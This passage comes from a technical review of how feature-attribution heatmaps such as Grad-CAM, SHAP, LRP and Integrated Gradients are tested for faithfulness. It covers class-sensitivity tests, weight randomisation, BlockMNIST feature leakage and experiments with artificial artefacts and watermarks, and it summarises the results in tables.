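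One solution is to explain every class. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) criticises methods that explain only the predicted class because they discard the evidence for other classes, and it computes scores for any class the user chooses. But Jethani and colleagues doubt that people can combine a separate explanation for each class, and *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) objects that separate explanations ignore how the class probabilities relate to one another. Weight of evidence avoids the second problem by comparing classes directly.

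A simpler safeguard is to report two probabilities with every shortened explanation, one from the full input and one from the displayed features alone. For the toy input these would be 0.73 and 0.88, and the gap would show that the explanation omits something that counts against "cat". The second probability depends on what replaces the hidden features, so a small gap does not rule out an important omission, although a large gap is still a reason for concern.

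## Whether highlighted features depend on the class at all

An explanation method can take a class as one of its inputs and still produce nearly the same heatmap for every class. A "cat" heatmap that covers an animal's face looks convincing, but the "dog" heatmap may cover the face too. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that people who see an unexpected heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A plausible heatmap is no more reliable, because a faulty method can make a flawed model look sound.

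Researchers therefore change the class, the model's weights or the training data, and check whether the heatmap changes as it should.

### Heatmaps for competing classes

Williamson and colleagues test whether heatmaps change with the class:

1. On the same image, make one heatmap for the predicted class and one for the runner-up.
2. Take the top 5% of pixels in each heatmap.
3. Compute the share of these pixels that the two heatmaps have in common.
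4. Over all the images, test whether the median share is below 50%.

A method passes if a standard statistical test supports a median below 50%. This is lenient, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of them. The methods all belong to the Grad-CAM family, which builds heatmaps from the activity of a late layer. For each network, Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 images and kept those that the network classified correctly. These are the results for ImageNet:

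| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE (their own) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The five existing methods failed in 10 of the 20 combinations. In nine of those failures, the p-value was 1, so the overlap was typically well above half.

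Every method passed on DenseNet's final convolutional layer, where an average image activates fewer than 20 channels (pattern detectors), compared with several hundred in the other networks. But when Williamson and colleagues used a later layer, with about 1,050 active channels, only CASE and Score-CAM passed.

The heatmaps for two classes may overlap heavily either because the method ignores the class or because the model uses the same features for both. In the toy classifier, for example, fur is rightly the top feature for both the cat logit and the dog logit. The runner-up is also often a class that resembles the predicted one, such as another species of shark, so the two may share features.

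CASE tries to remove what competing classes share. For class u, it computes γ_u, the derivatives of the class's score with respect to the activity of the chosen layer. It averages the corresponding derivatives for the three classes that the network most often confuses with u, which gives γ̄, and subtracts the part of γ_u that points in the same direction:

γ_u − (γ_u · γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) × γ̄.

In the toy classifier, the derivatives for fur, whiskers and collar are (4, 2, 0) for cat and (4, 0, 1) for dog. With dog as the only competing class, the fraction is 16/17 and the result is (0.24, 2, −0.94). Fur falls from 4 to 0.24, so whiskers now have the largest value. Like Grad-CAM, CASE then sets negative values to zero, so it would leave out the collar.

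CASE passed the class test every time partly because the test penalises exactly the overlap that CASE removes. A removal test on the same heatmaps gave a more useful result. On ResNet, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by 0.134 to 0.141 for all six methods, although four of them had failed the class test. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM failed the class test but lowered confidence by 0.154 and 0.147, significantly more than CASE's 0.132. A removal test can't detect whether a heatmap depends on the class, because if a method highlights the animal for every class, removing the animal will still lower the predicted class's score.

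### Patches that matter for only one class

To find out whether the method or the model causes the overlap, one needs images in which different classes depend on different features. *Do Explanations Explain?* describes how to make them. The researchers start with a picture of random noise and adjust one patch of it to minimise

−(output for class a) + (output for class b with the patch − output for class b without it)².

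The patch then supports class a but has almost no effect on class b, so a good heatmap should highlight it for a but not for b. A second test uses pictures with two patches, one for each class, and the highlighted patch should switch with the class. In both tests, lower scores are better, and a score near 1 means the method barely distinguishes the classes.

| Method | Two patches | One patch |
|---|---|---|
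| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| IBA | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Derivatives | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| FullGrad | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, and IBA does something similar by adding noise inside the network. Extremal Perturbation did best with two patches but poorly with one. The researchers suggest that methods based on removal may select the only informative feature in the picture, even when explaining a class that the feature doesn't support. The choice of layer also mattered, as Grad-CAM++ scored 0.47 with two patches when it used the last block of layers but 0.98 when it used the first.

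Grad-CAM did well here but failed Williamson and colleagues' test on three of four networks. The most likely reason is that the top two classes for a photograph often share features, whereas the researchers designed these patches not to. Grad-CAM's coarse resolution may also contribute, because 5% of the pixels cover only two or three cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and the features that separate two breeds of dog can fall within the same cell. Grad-CAM therefore seems able to respond to the class, although noise images with artificial patches are very unlike photographs.

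### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed keeping the image fixed and changing the model. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps from before and after. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on random labels.

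*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports that plain derivatives pass these tests, while Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and derivatives multiplied by the input fail. Multiplying by the input may cause failure because a black pixel has a value of 0, so its score is 0 whatever the weights are. A bright object on a black background will therefore stay visible in the heatmap even if the derivatives are random.

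Passing these tests is a minimal requirement. A heatmap can change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong features.

### Large derivatives and useful pixels

Shah and colleagues set a harder test for plain derivatives, which is whether the pixels with the largest derivatives are the ones that help to tell the classes apart. They compute the derivative of the predicted label's logit with respect to each pixel and rank the pixels by the size of the derivative, ignoring its sign. They then train one new network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. The score is

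DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means pixels with small derivatives are more useful than those with large ones. ROAR, which removes only the top-ranked pixels, doesn't make this comparison.

They compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which had been through training on adversarially perturbed images:

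| Dataset | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Positive | Positive, and higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | About the same as random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |

Training against larger perturbations raised the scores further. With 20% of the pixels, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after robust training.

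Shah and colleagues say the main limitation of DiffROAR is its assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but accept that the assumption prevents a conclusive test. The pixels ranked highest for robust networks also often trace the object, so the shape of the mask may account for part of the result, as with ROAR.

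### Derivatives that mark an empty location

To avoid relying on retraining, Shah and colleagues made a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with lines through it, the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square almost never changed their predictions, so the predicted label depended on the digit.

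The derivatives of ordinary networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this error feature leakage, because the heatmap for one image also marks places where other images have their digits. To test this explanation, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top, and the derivatives of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

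A simpler dataset shows how this happens. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, 1 or −1, and all the others are 0. The sum of the first five numbers always equals the label, and its derivative with respect to each of them is 1, wherever the label is. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network can arrive at a solution whose derivatives are likewise equally large at the first five positions and zero at the last five. They found the same pattern in a network with 10,000 hidden units. In a robust version of that network, the derivatives singled out the position that held the label.

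Putting a −1 in an empty position would lower the sum, so the derivatives correctly show what would change the output, but they don't show which position supported the label. In the simple dataset, multiplying each derivative by its input would remove the empty positions from the highlights, because they contain 0. But the second block in BlockMNIST isn't empty, and Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted it in ordinary networks, though none did in robust networks.

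### Datasets that force a model to use a feature

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which features a model uses. Zhou and colleagues get around this by changing the labels as well as the images. They take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph a new label by tossing a coin, so nothing about the bird predicts the label. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with one of the two labels. A network can do better than chance on new images only by using the artefact.

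They trained 100 networks in this way, each with one of five artefacts, and analysed the roughly 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. Almost all of the attribution should fall in the region that the artefact can affect. This also applies to images without the artefact, because its absence is evidence for the other label.

| Method and artefact | Share of the image that the artefact can affect | Share of the attribution in that region |
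|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all artefacts | 40% | 69% |
| SHAP, watermark | 31% | 82% |
| SHAP, blurring | 36% | 47% |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% |
| All five methods, blurring | 36% | 45% |

A random heatmap would put 31% of the attribution in a region covering 31% of the image. SHAP was the best of the five methods and LIME the worst, with 49% on average. The other three were SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and derivatives. None of the five reliably found every artefact, and Zhou and colleagues note that even methods that pass the weight-randomisation test did badly.

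They also let the birds carry some information by keeping each original label with probability r. For a perfect network, one can calculate how much credit the artefact deserves. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the artefact alone and at most r with the bird alone. The artefact therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. Averaging these and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the artefact a share of at least

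1.5 − r.

If r is 0.7, at least 80% of the attribution should go to the artefact. SHAP's attribution to watermarks correctly fell as r rose, but its attribution to most other artefacts hardly changed.

One text experiment used beer reviews with random labels. Every article was changed to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so only the articles could reveal the label. The network was more than 97% accurate. Its attention weights control how much each word counts inside the network, and some researchers read them as explanations. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, although they made up 7.9% of the words.

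These artefacts are artificial, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the methods may do better on natural data. However, artefacts like those in the photographs could also occur in practice. If a hospital that treats many cancer patients stamps its scans with a watermark, a model could learn to detect the watermark instead of the disease.

### Watermarks that mean something and watermarks that don't

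In 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, so the researchers concluded that LRP had shown that the model relied on it. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution methods would highlight a watermark anyway.

They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks under three conditions:

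- Tied to the class: 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark.
- Balanced: half the pictures of each animal had it.
- Absent: no picture had it.

The condition affected what the networks learned. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, networks from the tied condition scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the balanced condition scored 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

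Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures, with and without the watermark. For each attribution method, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. A result of 2 means that watermark pixels got twice the average importance. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Tied to the class | Balanced | Absent |
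|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored 1.79. In pictures without the watermark, the same area scored between about 1 and 1.25 in every condition.

The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation (R²) in the watermark's importance, depending on the method. The type of training, in which the watermark was either tied to the class or balanced, explained only 2% to 3%. Including networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%.

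The 2% to 3% figure slightly understates the effect of training because half the pictures in that comparison had no watermark, and training made very little difference for them. A rough calculation from the averages and standard errors for watermarked cat pictures gives about 11% for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. Even so, someone who saw a score of 1.8 for one network would have little idea whether that network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

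Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to how conspicuous a feature is, whatever the model has learned. The attributions for networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance, but the watermark may really have disturbed these networks, since their score fell from 0.90 on pictures without watermarks to 0.87 when half the pictures had one. In the balanced condition, a network may also need the watermark as a suppressor, to correct for its effect on the pixels underneath. High importance can therefore be accurate in all three conditions, even though the watermark is connected to the class in only one.

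The strongest evidence for their conclusion comes from reversing the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information and the retrained networks were just as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. Gradient SHAP compared each picture with an all-zero picture, which was now white instead of black, so a pale watermark had become similar to the reference. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the importance.

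Clark and colleagues found a similar effect in 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles when they made whole pictures lighter or darker. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in lighter pictures, whether or not lightness was related to the class. Deconvolution did this only when training had linked lightness to the class.

All these scores are absolute values, so they don't show whether a feature counts for or against a class. A network from the tied condition should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog" and against "cat", so an accurate method would give it a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other. Taking absolute values removes this difference in sign. In the balanced condition, positive and negative scores within the watermark could cancel out, but their absolute values would still add up to a large total. The study therefore tests only whether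 a feature's general importance indicates that it is related to the class. It also used only one type of network and the methods' default settings.

### Which methods pass which tests

A dash means that these studies didn't report the test for that method.

| Method | Separates classes on artificial patches | Changes when weights are random | Highlights only the digit in ordinary BlockMNIST networks | Finds artefacts that the network must use | Separates tied from balanced watermarks |
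|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes | – | – | Inconsistently | – |
| Derivatives | Partly | Yes | No | Inconsistently | – |
| Integrated Gradients | Partly | No | No | – | Barely |
| Guided Backprop | Barely | No | No | – | – |
| SHAP | Barely | – | – | Inconsistently, but best of five | Barely |
| LRP | – | – | No | – | Barely |

The SHAP results come from different versions of the method, so one version's success is weak evidence that another works. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing scores back through the network, barely separated the patches, while the SHAP method in Zhou and colleagues' study was the best at finding artefacts.

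A heatmap's accuracy can depend as much on the network as on the method that produces it. On BlockMNIST, robust training corrected the heatmaps from all six methods that Shah and colleagues tried, but those heatmaps explain the robustly trained network, not the ordinary one.
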